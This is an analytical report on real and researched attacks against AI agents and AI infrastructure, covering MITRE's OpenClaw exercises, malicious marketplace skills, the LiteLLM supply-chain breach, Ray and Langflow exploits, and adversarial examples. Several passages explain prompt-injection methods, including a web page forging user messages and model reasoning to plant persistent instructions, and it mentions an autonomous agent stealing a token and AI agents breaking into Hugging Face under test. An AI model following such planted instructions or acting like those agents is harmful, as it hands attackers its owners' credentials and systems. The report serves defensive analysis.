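On 9 February 2026, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense published a short MITRE report on four ways of attacking OpenClaw, the latest of which was six days old. Researchers carried out all four attacks, and MITRE doesn't record a criminal using any of them. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) labels every case study either "Incident" or "Exercise", and its July 2026 data lists all four as exercises. The report, however, describes them as "critical incidents", and Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, also uses the word "incidents".

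The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly searched Shodan, a search engine, for the title of OpenClaw's control panel and found hundreds of panels on the public internet. Some had no login, and he could get past the login on others because their owners had misconfigured the proxy, a server that relays requests to the panel.

In the panel, he could see the agent's settings, including unencrypted credentials for Anthropic's models, Telegram, Slack and Signal. He could also chat with the agent as if he were its owner. Through the chat, he obtained its standing instructions and ran commands, in at least one case with full administrator rights inside the agent's container (a closed-off environment on the machine).

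Three of the ten steps MITRE lists for this case are ones O'Reilly could have taken but didn't: altering the chat history, copying private conversations and sending messages in the owner's name. His search is good evidence that hundreds of people had left their control panels exposed, but it can't show whether anyone else had used one.

O'Reilly also carried out the second exercise, a day later. He published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" on the marketplace and hid a prompt injection in one of its files. The marketplace didn't display all the files in a skill, so users couldn't easily check the whole skill before downloading it. When someone used the skill, the injection made the agent run a command that contacted O'Reilly's server. The agent asked for permission first, but users agreed because he had registered a web address that looked like the marketplace's own. Apart from contacting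 the server, the command only warned users about skills they hadn't read.

O'Reilly used a script to make this skill look popular, which produced the more than 4,000 downloads within an hour that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reports. According to MITRE, 16 different users downloaded and ran it in the first eight hours. The larger number is easy to misread as a count of real users. *OpenClaw attacks*, an article by the security company Adversa AI, cites it alongside the exposed panels and concludes that "these attacks are happening now".

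The label "Exercise" depends here on who O'Reilly was and what he did with his access. Neither the 16 users nor the people who received the unauthorised version of Cline had agreed to a test. A criminal could have published the same skill with a different final command. The skill may also have endangered people who don't use OpenClaw. According to MITRE's summary, it made Clawdbot run the command, but according to MITRE's list of steps, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran it. If the list is right, employees at a company that bans OpenClaw could still install such skills in another agent.

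The third exercise, by the company DepthFirst, exploited the flaw CVE-2026-25253. The victim only had to click a link, and the attack then took milliseconds. A script on the linked page opened the victim's control panel in the background and gave it the address of the researchers' server. The panel accepted any address supplied this way and sent its access token there. The script then used the token to connect to the gateway, turned off the confirmation prompt for risky commands, moved the agent out of its container and ran commands directly on the computer.

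The attack reached the panel through the victim's own browser, so keeping the panel off the internet would not have stopped it. None of the nine steps involves manipulating the model's output, so complete resistance to prompt injection would not have stopped it either. The flaw would be just as serious in a control panel for ordinary software.

Aviatrix, a security company, gives this flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and lists versions before 2026.1.29 as affected. If the version number is a date, the fix came out three days before MITRE's date for the exercise. Aviatrix also labels the flaw "exploited in the wild", while MITRE records only the exercise. Aviatrix's label comes without a named attacker or victim, so it is not enough to count as observed exploitation.

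The last exercise did depend on the model. HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* describes a web page with hidden instructions that gave the researchers lasting control of the agent. The page looked like an official OpenClaw site, and the attack began when a user asked OpenClaw to summarize it. OpenClaw uses special markers to show the model where a web page ends and the user's message begins, and the researchers imitated these markers on the page. The model therefore read a forged user message approving an installation script, followed by forged reasoning, presented as the model's own, that concluded the script was safe to run. This is the weakness Ye and colleagues described, in which a model identifies who is speaking by how the text sounds.

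The script added instructions to a file that OpenClaw includes in its system prompt. From then on, whenever the user greeted the agent, it fetched a list of tasks from the researchers' server and carried them out. OpenClaw loaded the file again for each new conversation, so the instructions persisted. MITRE's record doesn't give a success rate for the forgery.

### Malicious add-ons

The evidence of real attackers is much better for the marketplace. Koi Security's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports an audit of all the skills its researchers could find there. According to The Hacker News (2026), 341 of the 2,857 skills (about 12%) were malicious. Of these, 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

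These skills had the names of ordinary tools, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a YouTube video summariser. Their instructions required the user to install another program first. That program was Atomic Stealer, which takes sensitive data from Apple computers. Its makers offer it to other criminals as a service, according to Trend Micro. SC Media's *OpenClaw agents targeted with 341 malicious ClawHub skills* adds that some skills spread backdoors and keyloggers, which record what a user types.

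Koi's researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw agent to help with the audit, which identified 341 malicious skills. The finding doesn't depend on that agent alone, because Trend Micro also examined skills that spread Atomic Stealer and found a high degree of overlap with Koi's 341.

By 16 February, Koi Security had counted 824 malicious skills, including some that pretended to scan other skills for malware. That was more than twice the earlier number, but ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to less than 8%. Unit 42 cites the security company Bitdefender, which found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first few weeks. The companies may have examined different skills or used different criteria, so the three percentages don't form a trend.

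Removing a skill from ClawHub doesn't remove every copy. Trend Micro found the same malicious skills on other skill distribution sites, and ClawHub's public GitHub repository still contained the code of skills no longer on the marketplace.

ClawHavoc counts as observed exploitation because someone offered working malware to real users. However, these figures are all counts of skills, not infected computers. Download numbers would be a poor way to estimate infections, since O'Reilly had shown that a publisher could easily inflate them.

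It is also doubtful how much of this was an attack on AI. Trellix reports that attackers actively exploited OpenClaw installations in January and February, but says the campaign began as social engineering and required the user to act. False installation instructions for a browser extension can fool people in the same way. The agent probably makes such attacks more damaging, though. Unit 42 points out that OpenClaw doesn't isolate a skill from the agent, so a malicious skill can use every account the agent has logged in to.

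An earlier attack used a connector instead of a skill. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to outside tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. Postmark, a service that sends emails for companies, had not registered the name "postmark-mcp" on npm, so someone else published a working MCP server under that name.

The first versions were harmless copies of Postmark's own tool, and the package reached more than 1,000 downloads a week. Then, in September 2025, its publisher released version 1.0.16, which added his address as a hidden recipient of every email the tool sent. Companies that installed the update gave him a copy of each message they sent through it, which might include details about their customers.

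MITRE classifies this case as an incident and credits Koi with reporting it. The model sent the tool a legitimate request to send an email, and the tool added one recipient that neither the model nor the user had chosen. Neither a defence against prompt injection nor a careful reading of the model's requests would therefore have detected the theft.

MITRE's July 2026 data include four exercises by researchers involving OpenClaw. They have no case study of ClawHavoc or any other criminal attack on OpenClaw.

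### Looking for chokepoints

A *chokepoint* is a step that many exploit paths share, so blocking it stops several of them. To look for chokepoints, MITRE broke each of the four exercises into ATLAS techniques and joined them in an attack graph, a diagram with lines leading from each technique to the next. The lines meet at techniques that several paths share.

Sundar writes that the team "deduced chokepoint techniques" from this work. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense names three common kinds of step: prompt injection, getting the agent to use its tools, and changing the agent's configuration. It doesn't say how often each occurred or how many paths must share a step for it to count as a chokepoint. The step lists in ATLAS show prompt injection and tool use in three of the four exercises each, and configuration changes in two.

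MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense had already developed a more elaborate method for ordinary networks. Its *Top ATT&CK Techniques* ranks techniques by how common they are, whether they are chokepoints and whether defenders can act against them. According to Microsoft, the data on how common they are came from 1.1 million sightings of attacks between April 2019 and July 2021. The OpenClaw graph is based on four exercises, two of them by the same person. It helps show how the steps fit together, but not which steps criminals use most.

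The report nevertheless suggests using a technique's evidence level as a proxy for its real-world likelihood. It rates most techniques in its table as "demonstrated", and only supply-chain compromise and sending data out through the agent's tools as "realized". An exercise like these four can be enough to make a technique "demonstrated", so that rating is weak evidence of what attackers are doing.

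MITRE also says it found seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but doesn't mark which ones in the table they are. Vectra AI names two additions to ATLAS from that month, "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool" and "Escape to Host". Escape to Host, which means breaking out of a container to reach the machine it runs on, was new to ATLAS but isn't unique to OpenClaw. ATT&CK already had a technique with the same name, and ATLAS now also uses the technique to describe an exercise against 11 other frameworks for building AI applications.

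#### Four paths and four blocks

In all four exercises, outsiders ran commands through OpenClaw. The table shows which exercises each block would have stopped before that point, assuming the block works perfectly.

| Block | Open panel | Poisoned skill | One-click takeover | Hidden text on a web page | Paths stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model never follows planted instructions | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
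| Only the owner, in person, can weaken the safety settings | No | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| Nobody can open the panel without the right login | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| The agent can't run commands at all | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |

These results differ from a simple count of ATLAS techniques, for three reasons.

ATLAS lists prompt injection in three exercises, but better resistance to it would have stopped only two. In the third, the open panel, O'Reilly typed his requests straight into the owner's chat window, although MITRE labels that step indirect prompt injection. The agent had no reason to distrust the requests, and a filter that looks for instructions in web pages and emails would not have checked them.

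Tool use also appears in three of the four exercises. In the fourth, the one-click takeover, the script sent its command through the gateway, bypassing the model, which ATLAS classes as a different technique. All four attacks relied on the command line, and removing it would have stopped them, but the two labels obscure this shared step.

Two exercises involved changing the configuration, but preventing that change would have stopped only one of them. In the web page attack, the agent ran the researchers' script before the script altered the configuration file. Protecting the file is worth doing because it would have denied the researchers lasting control, but it would not have stopped their first command.

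Removing OpenClaw's access to the command line is the obvious way to block these attacks, but it's the one users would like least, since many of them installed OpenClaw to do things on their computers. It also wouldn't have stopped O'Reilly from reading the credentials in the open panels, which displayed them without anyone running a command.

The first three blocks together would also have stopped all four paths and left the agent with its command line, but the first isn't available because no current model resists every injection. A defender who wants to keep the command line would have to settle for limiting what a successful attack achieves, for example by running commands only in a container that holds no credentials and that the agent can't leave.

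Including the two real campaigns alongside the four exercises changes the ranking again. None of the four blocks would have stopped postmark-mcp, which never needed to run a command through the agent, and they would have done little against ClawHavoc when users installed the malware themselves. A reliable check of every add-on would have stopped only one of the four exercises, O'Reilly's skill, but it would also have stopped ClawHavoc and postmark-mcp, the only two of the six paths that criminals are known to have used. The check would have to cover every update as well, because the first versions of postmark-mcp were clean.

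The chokepoint analysis still covers only six paths, so its results depend on which cases are included. Adding another exercise like the one-click takeover would shift the numbers again.

### What the project itself worries about

OpenClaw's community wrote its own threat model, a list of what could go wrong and how serious it would be. An early version, OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), is dated 4 February, five days before MITRE's report. OpenClaw and MITRE both describe attacks using ATLAS vocabulary, but they rank them differently.

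MITRE looked for recurring steps, while OpenClaw's current *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* rates each threat by likelihood and impact. Its highest priorities are direct prompt injection, malicious skills and credential theft by a skill. The last two concern the marketplace, and that emphasis matches what criminals did more closely than MITRE's selection of cases does.

The ratings involve more judgement than the matrix suggests. Credential theft by a skill and unauthorised commands both have a medium likelihood and a critical impact, but credential theft is in the top priority class and unauthorised commands are one class lower. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as the experience with ClawHavoc, but the scores don't reflect it.

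MITRE and OpenClaw also differ over tampering with the agent's configuration. MITRE names it among the most common techniques, although it lists the countermeasures as "still under investigation". OpenClaw puts checks on the integrity of its configuration among its medium-term recommendations, behind better approval of commands and restrictions on which websites the agent can fetch.

MITRE and OpenClaw differ most over the open control panels. MITRE made them one of its four cases, whereas OpenClaw's rules for reporting vulnerabilities exclude exposure to the public internet. The rules also exclude attacks that consist only of prompt injection and don't get past a security boundary. The project does treat prompt injection as a threat, so these exclusions only determine what it accepts as a flaw in its code.

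The rule has some justification, because users decide where to run the program and developers would otherwise receive a report for every panel someone left open. But hundreds of users made the same mistake, which suggests that the software made it easy. The exclusion also affects the public record. MITRE's entry for the open panels has no CVE number, while its entry for the one-click takeover does, so a company that follows only CVEs would not learn about the open panels.

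MITRE and OpenClaw largely agree about the weakness in skills but differ over where to act. MITRE suggests limiting the permissions of the agent's tools, which reduces the damage a bad skill can do once installed. Most of OpenClaw's existing controls try to keep bad skills off the marketplace. A publisher's GitHub account must be at least 14 days old, software scans each skill for known signs of abuse, and a language model reviews what the skill would do.

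OpenClaw admits that new ways of disguising code can get past the scans, and that some checks run only if the marketplace's operator sets them up. Anyone can also get a 14-day-old account by waiting. Once a user installs a skill, nothing isolates it from the agent's own powers. Isolating skills is among the project's most urgent recommendations, and it would limit the harm from a malicious skill that got past every check.

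## Ray, Langflow and LiteLLM: attacks on the software around the model

The one-click takeover of OpenClaw would have worked just as well on a program unrelated to AI. Criminals have made similar attacks on software that companies run around their models, and none of these attacks had to fool a model. The targets include Ray, which spreads AI work over many machines; Langflow, which lets people build AI workflows by connecting blocks on a screen; and LiteLLM, which passes requests to models from different companies.

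Public evidence of real exploitation is generally better for attacks on the software around the model than for prompt injection, partly because these attacks are easier to observe. Companies run the software on their own machines and can look for signs of a break-in. Researchers can set up decoy servers, and package registry operators can count downloads of a malicious release. Outsiders could do none of this for EchoLeak, so the better evidence doesn't prove that criminals prefer to attack the surrounding software.

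### Ray: a job interface without a login

Training a large model, or running one for many users, takes more than one computer. Ray, an open-source program from Anyscale, divides the work among a group of computers called a cluster. A developer sends Ray a job, which is a piece of code, and the cluster runs it.

Ray's job interface had no login, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run code on the cluster or delete other people's jobs. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*, the security company Bishop Fox discovered the flaw in August 2023, and it has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

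Anyscale did not accept that Ray's open job interface was a vulnerability. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), the company announced fixes for four of five problems that researchers had reported, and called them "bugs rather than vulnerabilities". The job interface was the fifth. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, the company's position is that the report is irrelevant because Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network.

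This argument has some merit. Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, so a login would keep strangers out but wouldn't make the code any safer. But the argument assumes that every customer will build a closed network around Ray, and many didn't. OpenClaw's developers take much the same position on control panels that users leave open to the internet.

Attackers were already using the open interface in September 2023, two months before Anyscale published its position. The first campaign, which became known as ShadowRay, lasted until March 2024, according to BeyondMachines. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* describes thousands of hijacked servers around the world. Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks, also says that most tools that check software for known flaws didn't report the CVE because it was marked "disputed", so many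 development teams got no warning.

Oligo found a second campaign in early November 2025. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe attackers who took over Ray clusters and turned them into a self-spreading botnet, a network of hijacked computers. They wanted computing power, which they used to mine cryptocurrency. According to BeyondMachines, one wave delivered its malicious code through GitLab and ended on 5 November. Another wave began on 17 November and used GitHub.

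The size of this second campaign is uncertain. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* quotes Oligo's figure of more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand during the first campaign. Attackers could reach these servers but may never have hijacked many of them. The older figures are also a little odd. If only a few thousand servers were exposed in 2024 and attackers compromised thousands, they took over most of them. That is possible when servers require no login, but Oligo may also have counted exposed servers differently the second time.

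Since version 2.52.0, Ray has let users require an access token, but the feature is off by default. Someone registered a second CVE for that version, and the catalogue's administrators withdrew it. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), they did so because it did not describe a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and conflicted with the older entry. At the end of 2025, after two campaigns, a newly installed Ray cluster still accepted jobs from anyone who could reach it unless its owner turned on the token requirement.

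### Langflow: attacks within a day

Langflow users build AI workflows from ready-made blocks and can add their own code. Two flaws, CVE-2025-3248 and CVE-2026-33017, let people without an account run code on a Langflow server. The flaws are separate, so installing the fix for the first did not protect a company from the second.

In May 2025, the US agency CISA added the 2025 flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which many defenders use to decide what to fix first. CISA lists a flaw there only if it has reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, but it doesn't usually publish that evidence. The entry therefore shows that attacks took place, but not how many there were or what the attackers took.

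The 2026 flaw became public on 17 March 2026. Sysdig, which sells security software for cloud systems, was running *honeypots*, decoy servers meant to attract attackers. According to SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026), the first attack to steal data came just under 25 hours after the flaw became public. Sysdig's own account puts the earliest attempts in hours 20 to 21, slightly later than the "within 20 hours" in the headline.

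Those earliest attempts came from four internet addresses, which all sent the same attack within minutes of each other. Sysdig thinks one operator was probably behind all four. It recorded six addresses in the first 48 hours, so there may have been only three attackers.

Sysdig's timings come from a honeypot and don't document a real victim. Whatever the attackers copied was bait. But someone who scans the internet for vulnerable servers can't easily tell which ones are decoys, so real Langflow servers very probably received the same requests. SC Media mentions that Langflow has more than 145,000 stars on GitHub, but that doesn't show how many servers were vulnerable, because a star only means that somebody has bookmarked the project.

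CISA had not yet added the new flaw to its catalogue when Sysdig published its findings. Even a company that didn't wait for the catalogue entry before patching had very little time. If a flaw like this becomes public on a Friday evening, the first attacks may arrive on Saturday afternoon, when the person who installs updates is at home.

### LiteLLM: credentials stolen through a security scanner

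LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that gives a company's programs a single way to reach more than 100 model providers (SiliconANGLE, *Forcepoint details TeamPCP supply chain attack*, 2026). It needs an access key for each provider the company uses, so keys that might otherwise be scattered across many programs are often in one place.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. Security companies and the FBI attribute the attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group that targets developers' tools.

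The group did not break into LiteLLM directly. It first took over Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws and that LiteLLM's developers ran every time they built a new version. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), from a company that sells threat monitoring, reconstructs the sequence:

| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | An attacker exploits a badly configured build job at Trivy and steals a powerful access token |
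| 1 March | Aqua Security, Trivy's developer, replaces its credentials but doesn't shut the attacker out completely |
| 19 March | TeamPCP puts malicious code behind 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub add-on |
| 24 March, 10:39 | LiteLLM 1.82.7 appears on PyPI |
| 24 March, 10:52 | LiteLLM 1.82.8 appears on PyPI |

The first two steps resemble what happened at Cline, where the credentials were also not all replaced. According to SOCRadar, an autonomous agent called "hackerbot-claw" stole the original Trivy token, and TeamPCP used the remaining access three weeks later. If this is right, AI was used to steal the token but was not the target of the attack.

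In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, name three mistakes of their own that let a malicious scanner get LiteLLM's publishing credentials. The build system didn't require a specific version of the Trivy scanner, so it picked up the malicious one. Every step of the build, from testing to publishing, ran in the same environment. The publishing credentials were long-lived and stored as settings that any program in that environment could read.

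Accounts differ on the next step. CloudSEK, another company that sells security monitoring, writes that LiteLLM's own build produced and published the malicious versions. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attacker bypassed the build and uploaded them straight to PyPI. Willison (2026) also concluded on the day of the attack that someone had probably used stolen credentials to publish directly. LiteLLM's account is more convincing because its developers have the build records and found no malicious code in their main source code.

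#### What the malicious versions did

The first version hid its malicious code in LiteLLM's gateway. The second also contained a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so installing the package put a computer at risk even if nobody used it. Many people could have installed LiteLLM without knowing, because other AI tools, including several frameworks for building agents, install it automatically.

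The code collected cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines and access keys for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It encrypted them and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. According to Willison's list, it also looked for command histories and the wallets of at least eight cryptocurrencies. The attackers apparently wanted anything they could sell or use to gain further access.

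According to SOCRadar, the attack was discovered because a programming error made the malicious code keep starting new copies of itself until computers ran out of memory. Engineers who investigated the crashes traced them to LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that after the company raised the alarm, the project owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub and hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the owner's account as well.

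#### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM's developers say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, and most later accounts repeat this figure. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from the upload until PyPI blocked the package. By this account, the first warning from a user arrived 79 minutes after the upload.

PyPI's figure of 152 minutes is probably right. PyPI blocked the malicious versions, has no security product to sell, and counted more than 119,000 downloads of those versions. It estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, counting all versions. At that rate, there would be 68,000 installations in 40 minutes, far fewer than the malicious downloads alone. In 152 minutes there would be about 258,000. The 119,000 malicious downloads are 46% of that total, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installations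 take the newest version.

As with Cline, the number of downloads doesn't show how many people were victims. The official LiteLLM container image was safe because its developers had pinned the versions of everything in it. Users of LiteLLM's hosted service were also safe.

#### Whose secrets were in the archive

In August 2026, several security companies published analyses of an archive of stolen data. CloudSEK reported more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 build pipelines as potentially exposed. Corgea (2026) describes how the coverage that followed tied both numbers to the two malicious LiteLLM versions. That is misleading, as a comparison of what the different companies counted makes clear:

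| Number | What it counts | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 433,909 | Files in the archive | InfoStealers |
| 118,829 | Records of build machines that researchers could match to a company | InfoStealers |
| 2,488 | Company web domains in those records | InfoStealers |
| 2,188 | Organisations with dated records | SOCRadar |
| 2,085 | Organisations among these 2,188 with data from before 24 March | SOCRadar |

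The "434,000 pipelines" are almost certainly files. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) reports nearly the same number of files, and one pipeline can produce many files.

The last row matters more, because about 95% of the organisations lost data before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. The earliest record dates from 19 March, 18 minutes after TeamPCP released its malicious version of Trivy, a security scanner. Only 103 organisations first appear on 24 March, and some of those may also have lost their data through Trivy. CloudSEK lists Trivy and KICS, another security scanner, as sources of the data. The breach was therefore mostly of a security scanner, although InfoStealers calls it the largest AI supply-chain breach of the year.

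The LiteLLM attack could still have had many more than 103 victims. InfoStealers found many files that contain passwords or keys but nothing to identify the owner, and the archive may not include everything the attackers took. CloudSEK also warns that its figures describe possible exposure and don't prove that anyone broke into each listed company.

The evidence of harm from the wider campaign is firmer. SOCRadar cites CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, which has high confidence that attackers used the Trivy compromise to get into a European Commission cloud account and copy about 92 gigabytes of data. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) reports that the group has also published victims' names and threatened to release their data. The FBI expects criminals to keep using the stolen credentials long after the theft, so removing the malicious package doesn't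 protect a company that still uses the same passwords.

LiteLLM's developers released a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March. They had rebuilt their release system so that a security scanner no longer runs in the same environment as the publishing step, and had begun replacing the long-lived credentials with short-lived ones.

### Model files that run code

A model consists mostly of numbers, but some file formats for sharing models can also contain instructions. The best known is *pickle*, Python's standard format for saving data. When Python loads a pickle file, it rebuilds the saved data by following the steps in the file, which can include running a program. A developer who loads a downloaded model in this format may therefore run a stranger's code before typing a prompt.

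People have uploaded malicious files of this kind to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 models there that contained harmful code. One opened a connection that let someone at another address control the computer that loaded it. But the address belonged to a research network, and JFrog thought the uploader might have been a researcher. A year later, ReversingLabs found two models packed in an unusual way that caused Hugging Face's scanner to miss their harmful code. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a proof of concept than a criminal campaign.

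Both companies sell tools that check for such files. Their findings are good evidence that harmful models were publicly available, but neither company identified a victim. The evidence is weaker than for ClawHavoc, whose add-ons installed a password stealer that criminals were known to use.

Developers can avoid the problem by using safetensors, a format that stores only a model's weights and can't run code. But an attacker can still hide instructions in the prompt template that comes with the model.

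Hugging Face has also been a target itself: in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into it while they were under test.

### Ordinary attacks with an AI label?

CloudSEK, which sells a service that monitors AI systems, argues that LiteLLM's role as an AI gateway was important to the attack. It says attackers will target such gateways because they connect data, credentials and computing power. Its own data support this argument poorly, because most of the organisations in the archive lost their secrets through a scanner unrelated to AI. TeamPCP also put similar malware into a package from Telnyx, a communications company.

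The attacks on Ray, Langflow and LiteLLM would all have worked with an ordinary program in place of the model, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped them. Requiring a login or using a closed network would have protected Ray.

AI does change what an attacker can gain. People have hijacked servers to mine cryptocurrency for years, but the machines in an AI cluster are often much more powerful and expensive than an ordinary web server. Suppose a company rents 100 specialised processors at $3 an hour each, and an attacker takes them over for 48 hours over a weekend. The company pays $14,400 for that time, and if it's busy, its own work has to wait.

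Access keys for models are a newer target for thieves, who can use a stolen key to run their own queries at the owner's expense or sell it to someone else. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. In SOCRadar's data, 157 of the 2,188 organisations (7%) had exposed an OpenAI key, compared with 321 that had exposed an Amazon cloud key and 1,001 that had exposed more general login tokens. The share with exposed model keys would probably be much higher among machines that run LiteLLM as a gateway, since a gateway's purpose is to handle those keys, but nobody has published a separate count. The data also don't show whether anyone used the stolen keys.

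It probably also matters that the software is new. Ray's developers designed it for trusted networks, but then far more people started using it, and many put it on the open internet. Langflow had two critical flaws within about a year. Companies have hurried to adopt such tools, and someone who sets one up to try out an idea may not think of it as a server that needs protecting. But newness is only part of the explanation, because Trivy was an established security product and its developers also left a build job open to strangers.

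The defences are also ordinary, and they can conflict. PyPI advises developers to wait, for example three days, before installing any new version of a package, and the FBI suggests seven. Either delay would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM, which PyPI blocked within hours. But the same delay would have been dangerous for Langflow's users, because attackers were trying the new flaw within a day. PyPI recommends combining the delay with a tool that looks for known flaws, and two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security fixes by default. That exception works only if somebody has labelled the update as a security fix, which may never happen for a disputed flaw such as Ray's.

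## Attacks on the model itself: evasion, poisoning and copying

The criminals who attacked Ray, Langflow and LiteLLM did not need to attack a model. For about two decades, academic researchers have studied how an attacker could make a model misjudge an input (evasion), corrupt what it learns (poisoning) or reproduce it without permission (copying). If AI companies' accounts are right, copying now happens on a very large scale. There is hardly any evidence that criminals use the mathematical methods of evasion research, and the best-known recent work on poisoning is a laboratory experiment.

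### Evasion: a small change in the right direction

An *adversarial example* is an input that looks almost the same as a normal one but makes a model give a wrong answer. In the basic version, the attacker looks for the smallest change that works:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the original input, such as a picture of a fake login page, and f(x) is the model's output, "phishing". The change to the picture is δ, and ‖δ‖ is the size of that change.

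Tiny changes can be enough because a model adds up evidence from many places. Suppose a simple detector multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and labels the page as phishing if the total is above zero. One page scores 5. The attacker changes the brightness of every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, always in the direction that lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but together they lower it by 10, to −5, so the page gets through, although a visitor would probably see no difference.

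The attacker has to know whether to brighten or darken each pixel. For a neural network, he can calculate this from the *gradient*, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. If he has a copy of the model, he computes the gradient, adjusts all the pixels a little and repeats until the answer changes. Without a copy, he can send in many slightly different pictures and compare the scores, or alter the picture using a similar model and hope that it also works on the target.

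Nobody has a complete defence against adversarial examples, so if criminals aren't using them, effective defences aren't the reason. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, write that progress has been slow even on "toy" problems such as resistance to small changes in the input.

### What phishers did instead

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory. The team included researchers from Meta and Norton. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The consulting firm Gartner had predicted in 2020 that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve adversarial examples, poisoning or model theft.

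The team then asked a security company for data from its commercial phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to check features such as logos and login forms. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages connected with the 40 websites that phishers imitated most, so it sent them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that could conceivably be adversarial examples. The other pages they checked had been hard to classify only because they were unlike anything in the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

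The 100 pages contained these tricks, sometimes several on one page:

| What the phisher did | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Stacked or repeated forms and images | 10 |
| Put patterns in the background | 8 |
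| Disguised the words for logging in | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

None of this requires mathematics. Phishers have been disguising text from image-reading software for decades, and tricks like asking for a "Passwrd" still confused a modern detector.

Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't rule out that attackers used gradients, because a finished page doesn't show how its maker designed it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) ended a conference talk about the paper by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

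The choice of pages is a bigger problem, because all of them were pages the detector was unsure about. A more effective adversarial example would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so no analyst would have seen it. The study is therefore strong evidence that phishers use simple tricks with some success, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones.

In a 2021 contest, the organisers could see everything the attackers did. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. After every attempt they received the detectors' exact scores, which a real phisher wouldn't get. Four teams had perfect results. The winners, a team of two, needed only 320 queries, against 9,982 for the fourth-place team, but spread the work over 42 days. The third-place team, one person, finished in 12 days with 608 queries.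 The first- and third-place teams both relied on their knowledge of web pages. The winners had planned to build a copy of the detectors and attack that, but dropped the idea because it would have taken too many queries.

More recent papers mostly repeat the point for other kinds of detector. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient-based attacks impractical against systems that look for intruders in network traffic. Outsiders can't query these systems, and the traffic's features depend on each other, so an attacker can't change each one independently, as they could with pixels in an image. The paper's statement that there is no concrete evidence of such an attack comes from earlier work by Apruzzese, so it is not independent confirmation.

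Attackers can also search for adversarial examples without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the best one and tries again. Real attackers plainly try to get past models, whether or not they compute gradients.

Language models have made some kinds of evasion even easier. The seller of "military glasses" tried to get a wrong verdict from an AI ad reviewer, as a phisher does from a detector, by hiding plain-language messages to the model on his page.

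### Poisoning: 250 documents

Respondents to a 2020 survey of 28 companies, cited by Apruzzese and colleagues, worried more about poisoning than about any other attack on models. A poisoner can try to plant a *backdoor*, so that the model behaves normally until a particular word or phrase, the *trigger*, appears in its input.

Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. At that share, an attacker would need 260 million tokens of poisoned text for a model trained on 260 billion tokens. Larger models would require more, which would make poisoning them less practical.

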